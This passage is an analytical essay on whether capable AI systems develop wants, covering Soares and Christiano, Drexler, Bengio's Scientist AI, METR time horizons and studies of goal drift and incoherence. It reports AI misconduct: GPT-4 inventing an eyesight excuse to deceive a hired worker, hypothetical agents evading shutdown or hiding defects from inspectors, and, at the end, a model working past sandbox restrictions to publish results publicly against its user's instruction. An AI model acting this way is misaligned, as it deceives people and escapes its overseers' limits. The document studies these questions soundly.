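Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. An agent that forgets can still lose the dollar. Thornley would attribute the loss to the agent's memory rather than its preferences, which is fair, but developers who want a reliable agent might find complete preferences easier to work with.

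The outcome of this dispute has little effect on whether capable systems want things. An agent that prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone has preferences, even if it can't compare either with the album. If Thornley is right, we lose a reason to think that such an agent's wants form a single ranking of everything. This could matter for safety, because an agent that can't compare being shut down today with being shut down next week might not give up anything to get the extra week.

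### A theorem that starts from competence

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind assumed only that an agent is good at achieving a range of goals, and asked what it must have learned about its environment. They did not assume that its preferences are coherent, noting that current agents don't satisfy the usual axioms of rationality. Those agents can already do a good deal, which is some evidence against a tight link between competence and coherence.

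The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. At least two actions are available, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

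For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can work out how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to a certain other state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then for n greater than 1:

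|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals, and about 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of the world, although rare events can still be missing from it.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a worn lift button works 30% of the time. The experimenter tells the agent to press it 100 times and gives it a choice of two goals, that the button work at most r times or that it work more than r times. When r is small, a good agent will choose "more than r". As the experimenter raises r, the agent will switch to "at most r" at around 30, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

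In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that only has to achieve goals on the next step can be optimal even though its choices give no information about these probabilities. Their argument, like Soares's, therefore depends on tasks with more than one step.

They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observed environments.

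None of this shows anything about the agent's own preferences, because the goal is an input. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds a way of acting from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from behaviour and a model of the world, and their method finds the model from behaviour and the goal. They also note that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

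The agent in the theorem is a good example of great capability without any obvious standing want. It pursues whichever goal someone gives it, over up to n steps, and would pass Christiano's test for every goal in the set. In an environment like this, there is a best way to pursue each goal, so an agent can, without contradiction, be excellent at pursuing all of them and favour none. This doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an agent.

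The theorem's conditions also don't rule out a standing want. With δ at 0.1, an agent could give up a tenth of its chance of success at every task to pursue something else. Even a perfect agent may have several equally good ways to achieve a goal, and it could always choose the one that also serves another goal. Similarly, the model in the maze experiment tended to take the route with a useless key on it.

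## The case that capability without wants is normal

A program that translates contracts or predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable without wanting anything in an interesting sense. Animals do want food, mates and safety, and biologists can explain why. Several psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists therefore think that Soares and Yudkowsky put the burden of explanation on the wrong side. In their view, wants come from causes such as natural selection or deliberate design, not from capability alone, so anyone who expects a machine to have wants should be able to name the cause.

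This view explains why a mouse wants more than a supercomputer does. The comparison counts against the idea that wants simply grow with ability, though Soares could answer that a mouse is much better than a supercomputer at handling unpredictable situations.

### Drives that came from natural selection

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he thinks the goal has to come from elsewhere. He argues that reasoning in people comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, but that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

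In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argued that intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but that neither produces an urge to dominate. They noted that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates, and that orangutans are clever and largely solitary. They concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems don't need a survival instinct because they never had to evolve.

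These are good arguments against expecting one particular want. They are much weaker against the long-task claim, because the elephants all want something, even though they want different things. A female elephant with no interest in dominance will still walk around a fence to reach water. Pinker's account of purpose is also close to Soares's. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. A system that keeps reducing that difference despite obstacles has a behavioural want. Pinker denies only that the system's intelligence determines what it wants.

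Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the argument from evolution in more detail in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. He argues that every living thing descends from organisms that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal can do. AI developers select model parameters that reduce errors, network designs that learn efficiently, and data and training methods that produce useful systems, but they never select a system for keeping itself going.

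Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He also points out that many copies of a model can share improvements based on what all of them have encountered, so knowledge lasts without any individual copy having to survive.

In the revised essay, Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He says only that foundational survival drives do not emerge by default from current methods, a far smaller claim than the one in the original title. He lists several ways goals can still arise, including reinforcement learning and imitation of people, and calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers can change.

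Contingent agency may be common, however. Suppose that during training some long jobs fail because a server shuts down partway through. An agent that copies its work to a second server will score better, so training will reinforce the habit. The agent has then learned to get around one kind of shutdown, though no one selected it for survival. Drexler could fairly say that a different training environment would have avoided this. But if developers get most of an agent's ability from this kind of training, they will have to look for such habits every time.

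Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people have bred to be useful and pleasing. The comparison only partly supports his case, because breeding for usefulness can also strengthen a drive that persists where it has no use. A border collie with no sheep may try to herd children, although its breeders only wanted it to be useful on a farm. The breeders started with animals that already chased things, but a language model similarly starts with text by people who want to stay alive, gain influence and get their way. Drexler acknowledges this and expects a model's imitation of such drives to depend on context and to be easier to change than a real drive, which is plausible but needs testing.

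He also says that the burden of proof is unequal. His opponents have to show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while he has to show only that some capable designs avoid it. This argument works against the word "contradiction" in Soares's post, which a single working counterexample would refute, but not against "extreme surprise", because a rare exception can still be surprising. The counterexample would also have to be an actual system that does long tasks in the world, not just a design for one.

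The philosopher Maarten Boudry restates Drexler's distinction in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks people use "goal" both for the fixed drives of evolved creatures and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of programs, much as this report separates standing wants from task wants. He adds that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true, but it describes only when the model starts work, not how it behaves afterwards. A rescue dog, for example, may wait patiently for a command and then search rubble for hours.

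### Whether a narrow system could come to want more

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) that general competence doesn't bring general desires. An agent can acquire new beliefs by itself through learning, but it can acquire a new desire only by deriving it from one it already has or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

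They apply this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and other board games better than any person. A system needs what they call productive desires to act in many different settings, because these can direct behaviour across those settings. A desire to win at chess directs behaviour only at a chessboard. They argue that AlphaZero cannot turn this into a desire that would guide it in a kitchen or a bank, however well it plays, so general agency will not suddenly emerge from a narrow system.

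This argument explains well why nobody needs to worry about a chess program, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI in general. First, training is itself an outside influence, and it can change what a system pursues without anyone intending it to. Second, developers now train language models on thousands of tasks, and a habit that helps with most of them, such as getting access to more files, could become a productive desire.

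Jebari and Lundborg also allow that agents can derive new desires from old ones, to an extent that depends on what the agents believe. A chess program that knew about electricity and could send emails might derive a desire for a reliable power supply from its desire to win. AlphaZero can't do this because it knows nothing except the board. A language model already knows about power supplies, emails and banks, so even a narrow desire could affect its behaviour in many settings.

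### Large results from bounded services

Drexler has long argued that people don't need a single general agent to get the benefits of advanced AI. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and a report the following year, he described how developers could instead build a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. Such services could also design and improve AI systems.

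*The Resource Frame* describes how people might combine AI models for a large project. A city that wants a new tram line, for example, could have some models draft alternative routes and others estimate the costs and objections. The council would choose a route or ask for more options. Further models would carry out specific jobs, such as ordering rails, each with a fixed budget and limited authority. Another group would compare progress with the plan and report problems, and the council would revise the plan. Drexler wants to limit each system's authority and resources but not its intelligence. He says the structure reduces some risks and leaves others unaddressed.

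The proposal is realistic because organisations already build tram lines in much this way, and it doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It resembles Greenblatt's car company with people deliberately kept as the managers. It is therefore the council that wants the tram line, and the council can drop that goal at its next meeting.

In a footnote, Drexler remarks that getting a system to accept correction isn't a problem when the plan itself includes continual revision. But planned revision doesn't guarantee that the system will accept correction. Even if the council is due to review the route in June, a model told to finish the foundations by May may hide a crack from the inspectors. Short tasks and small budgets limit the harm this can do, but they don't stop the model from treating the inspectors as an obstacle.

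### Whether machine desire is only a metaphor

In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues that treating AI as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He regards a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device whose behaviour can be impossible to understand from its instructions. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide from a program's code whether its output has a given non-trivial property. Fortnow warns against mistaking this difficulty for evidence of desire.

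Readers replied to the post that the same reasoning would apply to people. If brains also compute, then either computation can produce something that at least appears to have desires, or people don't have desires. Another reader used Rice's theorem against the post, arguing that if nobody can predict a complicated program from its code, the practical alternative may be to predict it from its apparent goals, as Dennett suggested.

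The second reply is more useful because it doesn't depend on what brains are. Pinker's account of purpose also counts against Fortnow, because it explains purpose as feedback towards a goal state, a mechanism that engineers build every day. Fortnow is right that a program's complexity isn't evidence that it wants anything, but how the program responds to obstacles can be.

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* gives examples of exaggerated stories about AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a person through a website to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight. In fact, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano founded, had told the model to hire someone through that website. They gave it a false name and a credit card, dealt with the website on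 its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track.

Nothing in the full story suggests that GPT-4 had a plan of its own, but the model did invent an excuse about eyesight when the worker became suspicious. The essay explains the excuse as a statistically likely thing for such a person to say. That may well be how the model produced it, but the excuse also got the model past an obstacle to its assigned task. A model can therefore have a weak task want even if each sentence it writes is only a likely continuation.

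The essay also includes a disagreement about survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't first gather resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

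Mitchell's example shows that someone can pursue a goal without pursuing it at any cost. But people have other wants that restrain them, and a coffee isn't worth much trouble. Whether an AI system has similar restraints depends on how its developers built it, so neither Hinton's "any" nor Mitchell's example settles whether such a system would pursue a goal at any cost.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that to care about its own survival, a machine would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, and which would fall apart unless the machine kept maintaining it. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use, but whose motors overheat when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. The essay concludes that survival would have to be such a machine's core goal rather than a subgoal.

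This may be a good account of caring, but behavioural wants require much less. A chess program has no body to maintain, yet it protects its queen because this helps it win. Mitchell herself said that systems let loose with access to a person's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only playing a role. Anyone who accepts that has to ask what the systems will do, whether or not they count as wanting anything.

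### Tool AI

Building a very capable system without wants would be the most direct way to prove the view right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed one in 2012 in a critique of the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky now work. He called it tool AI and used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it with some alternatives, and the driver decides what to do.

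Karnofsky observed that an agent and a tool could make the same calculation, using the available data to find the action that scores highest on some measure. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would explain it to the user. A map program also passes Christiano's test easily, since it will find the quickest route or the one with the fewest tolls and has no preference about which the driver takes.

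This shows that finding a good action and taking it are separable. They may not stay separate in a long project, where people would have to consult the tool again after each surprise. A driver can also judge a route at a glance, but someone given a 400-page research plan by a tool might have to trust it.

### How Scientist AI separates prediction from action

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has proposed a much more detailed design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part chooses actions. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make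 AI More Trustworthy*, 2025).

LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. It hopes to increase the first while restricting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this would work in three stages.

The first stage changes the training data. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The computer refused to be switched off because it wanted to live." An ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a certain author wrote the sentence on a certain date, and would try to explain why. The design reserves plain statements of fact for things such as measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The system can then learn a lot about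 human drives without learning to imitate them.

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely a statement is, given a context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior assumptions with all the data. It can answer immediately or consider possible explanations first. In a simplified case, it might estimate a 60% chance that a drug reaches the brain, a 70% chance that the drug works if it gets there and a 10% chance that it works if it doesn't. The drug's overall chance of working is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. People could read the explanation and question each number.

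The third stage is an ordinary program that determines what happens to the answers. It can search databases or run software, under rules that people can inspect. It also queries the Predictor for how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm. The program measures this increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm occurs to the probability that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a program with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

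The most important restriction is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If customers believe a forecast that their bank will fail, for example, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Developers who kept whichever version of a system had the best record after release would therefore favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The Scientist AI design avoids this by fixing the data before training begins and judging every version against that data alone. The Predictor can still predict how its forecast would affect the bank, but training has never rewarded it for causing a failure.

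Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

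The proof is short, and the argument's strength depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. They argue that R should be, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users through 100 unsafe replies each, which requires the Predictor to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, because a single error in what the network has learned about harm could cause all 10,000 misjudgments.

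They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too small, but experiments alone couldn't show that R is small enough. The argument for C depends on training having no signal that points toward harm, so it would not cover a Predictor that developers later trained on the results of its own actions.

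Scientist AI was still a research programme in July 2026. The paper specifies what the first stage must achieve but gives no finished method, and the claims about accuracy assume enough data and computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, but nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can compete with leading models.

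Even a complete success would leave the original dispute open. The Predictor would answer questions brilliantly without any standing wants, as Christiano would expect. But if the surrounding program used it to finish a long project, Soares could still say that the whole system had a behavioural want, though people could read and replace it like a typed prompt.

Bengio's work also gives only limited support to the idea that capability without wants is normal. He thinks it is possible, but he says current training produces goals that nobody specified, partly by having systems imitate people and partly by rewarding systems for pleasing people. Drexler thinks the same pressure to please is a reason to expect no drive for survival. They could both be right, since a system might care a great deal about approval and not at all about its own survival.

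### Why people build agents anyway

Pinker's answer to the idea of a malevolent, all-powerful computer was simply not to build one. He knew of no projects to build a general artificial intelligence, and thought doing so was commercially dubious. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general agents that could plan and act by themselves.

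The writer Gwern Branwen had explained why this was likely in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read and approve each suggestion. If a project runs into 100 unforeseen problems and each waits four working hours for someone to make a decision, the delays add up to 400 hours, or about ten weeks. A company whose agents deal with the problems themselves could finish long before its rivals. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

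Soares and Yudkowsky give a similar reply to people who expect AI to stay passive. If a system only answers questions, someone will turn it into one that acts, because a system that acts can do more. For language models, this often takes little more than a scaffold.

Bengio and colleagues answer part of this objection. A Predictor that can't act can still be part of a system that does, because the surrounding program can look things up and use tools. But they leave the design of a full agent to later work, and warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove. If that kind of training is the cheapest way to improve an agent, companies will have a strong reason to use it.

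The argument from usefulness is a persuasive forecast of what companies will build, but it predicts that AI systems will have wants because companies deliberately build them in. It gives no reason to think that a capable system without wants would be hard to understand. Almost every new car has a radio because buyers like them, but the engine doesn't need a radio to run. Similarly, commercial pressure could make capable systems without wants rare even if they were possible to build. Soares claims that capability and wants are more closely connected than that.

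## What was predicted in 2023 and how AI systems have behaved since

When Soares wrote his post, no AI system could do the kind of long task he had in mind, so nobody could check whether systems capable of it had wants. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, and researchers have studied how they behave during them. How much this evidence should change anyone's mind depends on what each side expected.

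### Surprise as low probability

An event is surprising if people thought it improbable beforehand. If two people gave it different probabilities, the event supports the view of whoever gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Soares and Christiano gave no figures, so the ones below are invented.

| What people observe | Probability on a view like Soares's | Probability on a view like Christiano's | Result |
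|---|---|---|---|
| A system weak at long tasks has no wants | 95% | 95% | Favours neither |
| A system strong at long tasks has no wants | 5% | 50% | Favours Christiano ten to one |
| A system strong at long tasks has wants | 95% | 50% | Favours Soares about two to one |

If someone thinks the two views equally likely and then sees a system do long tasks without wants, the odds on Soares's view move from 1:1 to 1:10, so its probability should fall from 50% to 9%. For someone who started at 80%, it should fall to 29%.

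On these figures, Soares was right not to change his mind in response to GPT-4 if it was weak at long tasks. Both sides expected weak systems to want little, so seeing one is no reason to favour either view. But Christiano complained that systems were already improving at longer tasks and still showed no wants. Suppose that, for systems able to do tasks of middling length, Soares expected no wants with 80% probability and Christiano with 90%. Seeing one such system without wants would favour Christiano's view by only 1.125 to one, and seeing five independent ones would favour it by 1.8 to one. That would justify only a small change of mind, but Christiano wasn't asking for a large one.

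The table also shows that it would take four independent systems with wants to offset the evidence against Soares's view from one system without them. Four models from companies that use similar training methods aren't independent. Anyone who calls an outcome an extreme surprise should therefore say in advance what would count as that outcome.

Christiano's demand for a specific task was therefore reasonable. Unless someone specifies how well a system must do at long tasks to count as strong, a defender of Soares can put every system without wants in the top row of the table, where it doesn't count as evidence against him. Another participant in the thread offered an answer Soares had given to a similar request. In that test, developers would train a model only on text written before 1991 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares did not expect the next generation of models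 to come up with the idea of aiming the machine at human values indirectly, for example by aiming it at what people would want if they understood more.

This is a demanding test of original thought, but it doesn't mention wants. A model could pass it in a single answer without having to get around any obstacles, and even a system with very strong wants could fail it. The test also came with the admission that it measured the relevant ability only tangentially, so Christiano never got the task he had asked for.

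### The bookstore novel

One participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that won at least half of their blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges could be people, or language models that agreed with people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. He gave an 85% chance that, if this happened, a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 60% that a tool-like system could write such novels by the deadline.

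The deadline has passed, and nobody appears to have judged either prediction. Judging the novel-writing part would be expensive but straightforward, since it would only require paying enough people to read enough novels. The part about tools is harder to judge, and Turner admitted when he made the prediction that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept.

A commenter in the thread argued that this left out almost everything the two sides disagreed about. The commenter compared the difference between a tool and an agent to the difference between living and non-living matter, and thought researchers needed many more scientific insights before they could measure it. Turner answered that he wanted a bet, not a formal boundary. He suggested leaving unclear cases undecided, or asking a random group of AI researchers to rate how strongly a system seemed to want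 things. He also pointed out that Soares must have relied on some observation when he judged that the models of 2023 wanted little.

Turner had the stronger argument, because if nobody can tell whether a system wants things, Soares can't use the absence of wants in 2023 as one of his two starting observations. Another participant suggested a definition with two conditions. The first is that nobody could usefully describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The second is that a random sample of its behaviour would almost never include a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The first condition is close to having no standing wants, so an experimenter could at least begin to check it by changing the instructions.

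However, even a clear win for Turner would have shown little, because outside events rarely disrupt the writing of a novel. He also made a prediction that was much easier to judge, that by the same date there would be a new defence of the views held at Soares's institute and many people still wouldn't have changed their minds. Soares and Yudkowsky published their book defending those views in 2025.

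### How much longer the tasks have become

METR's time horizons are the best available record of how far AI systems have moved from "weak at long tasks" towards "strong" in the table of invented probabilities. The figures below are for tasks that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
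| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon grew more than 250-fold in three years.

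The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview shows roughly the limit of what the test can measure.

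The GPT-4 figure supports Soares's judgment that the AI of 2023 was bad at long tasks. But he never said how many hours a task must take to be long enough. His examples included large, novel engineering projects, which can take people years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double seven more times to reach even a one-year task. A defender of Soares could therefore say that his claim hasn't really been tested yet. Christiano predicted this sort of reply, and it has become less convincing now that models can do work that takes a skilled person two days.

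### Whether models use all their ability

A model might fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards the goal someone gives it:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

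R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A weak model that fully uses its abilities still scores 1.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could measure well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers averaged only 16 cm, it would score 0.5.

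To estimate R*, the researchers first asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the same approach for harder tasks, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height while random accidents interfered with the model's actions.

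Most of the eight models tested did worse than their abilities allowed. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

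A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task. The researchers also knocked down a tower while the model was building it, to see whether it would rebuild. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild. But goal-directedness was not strongly related to ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

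This counts modestly against Soares, who would expect more able models to be more determined. But the comparison covers only eight models in one simple environment, and the researchers couldn't properly test models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the environment's responses. A low score may also reflect a competing want rather than a weak one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times.

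### Keeping a goal and giving it up

A system needs to keep its goal to finish a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage investments for a simulated firm. They used the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before the conversation, to give the model a goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The available stocks forced it to choose between the two. It then received news stories and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

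The researchers measured how far a model drifted by comparing its investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted the most. All four models drifted much less when the prompt stressed that profit was their only goal.

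In another test, the models had to pursue profit as a means to reducing emissions, then notice when they had made enough money and switch back to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 rounds of investing for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

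Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the earlier rounds with meaningless padding of the same length, the models drifted much less, so the length of the record was not the main problem. When they replaced only the models' own earlier replies with nonsense, the models drifted more as the number of such replies grew. The models seem to have drifted because they continued whatever they had been doing. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains tentative.

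Newer models drifted much less from their assigned goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a more explicit prompt and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and gave its investments and conversation to a newer model. Several newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the assigned goal.

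In the experiment most relevant to Christiano, the researchers gave each model the profit goal for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting was much better at switching.

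A model that keeps pursuing its old goal after a new instruction may have a lasting want for it, or may not have noticed the instruction. Menon and colleagues changed the prompt at the top of a long record without announcing it, and they couldn't tell whether the models had overlooked the change or chosen to follow the earlier conversation. Pointing out the change to the models would help show which.

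They also warn that an agent that resists drift might be harder to correct. In these experiments, however, the GPT-5 models resisted drift the most and also changed course immediately when the system prompt changed. Soares was right to expect better agents to hold their goals more firmly, but, as Christiano argued, an agent can hold a goal firmly and still drop it when its instructions change.

### Errors that point in no direction

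If a capable system fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should all tend the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how often this happens by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the total error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

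error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and is wrong 20 times. Its error is mostly bias if the 20 wrong answers are all the same, and mostly variance if they are scattered.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were, if anything, less coherent.

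Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would weaken the case for Soares's broader worries, but the paper's measure of incoherence doesn't really support it. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though its errors are tiny. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

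If an autopilot always lands an aircraft within a metre of the runway's centre line, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, its error is almost all variance, but it is clearly aiming for the runway. Wanting, in the behavioural sense, is a matter of how reliably a system reaches an outcome, so a model whose few remaining errors are random may want that outcome very strongly.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion. It focuses on the main experiment, which groups benchmark questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Comparing attempts at the same question is better, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the scatter, because a model that starts badly may reason for longer.

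One of the experiments partly supports Soares. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. They didn't think this had happened to any significant extent in the tasks they studied, but it seems to have happened in the incidents of 2026.

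### Agents that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside, they had generally stopped and gone back to the user. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

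In one case, the company asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. Its user told it to post the results only in the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions, then published the results on the website. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

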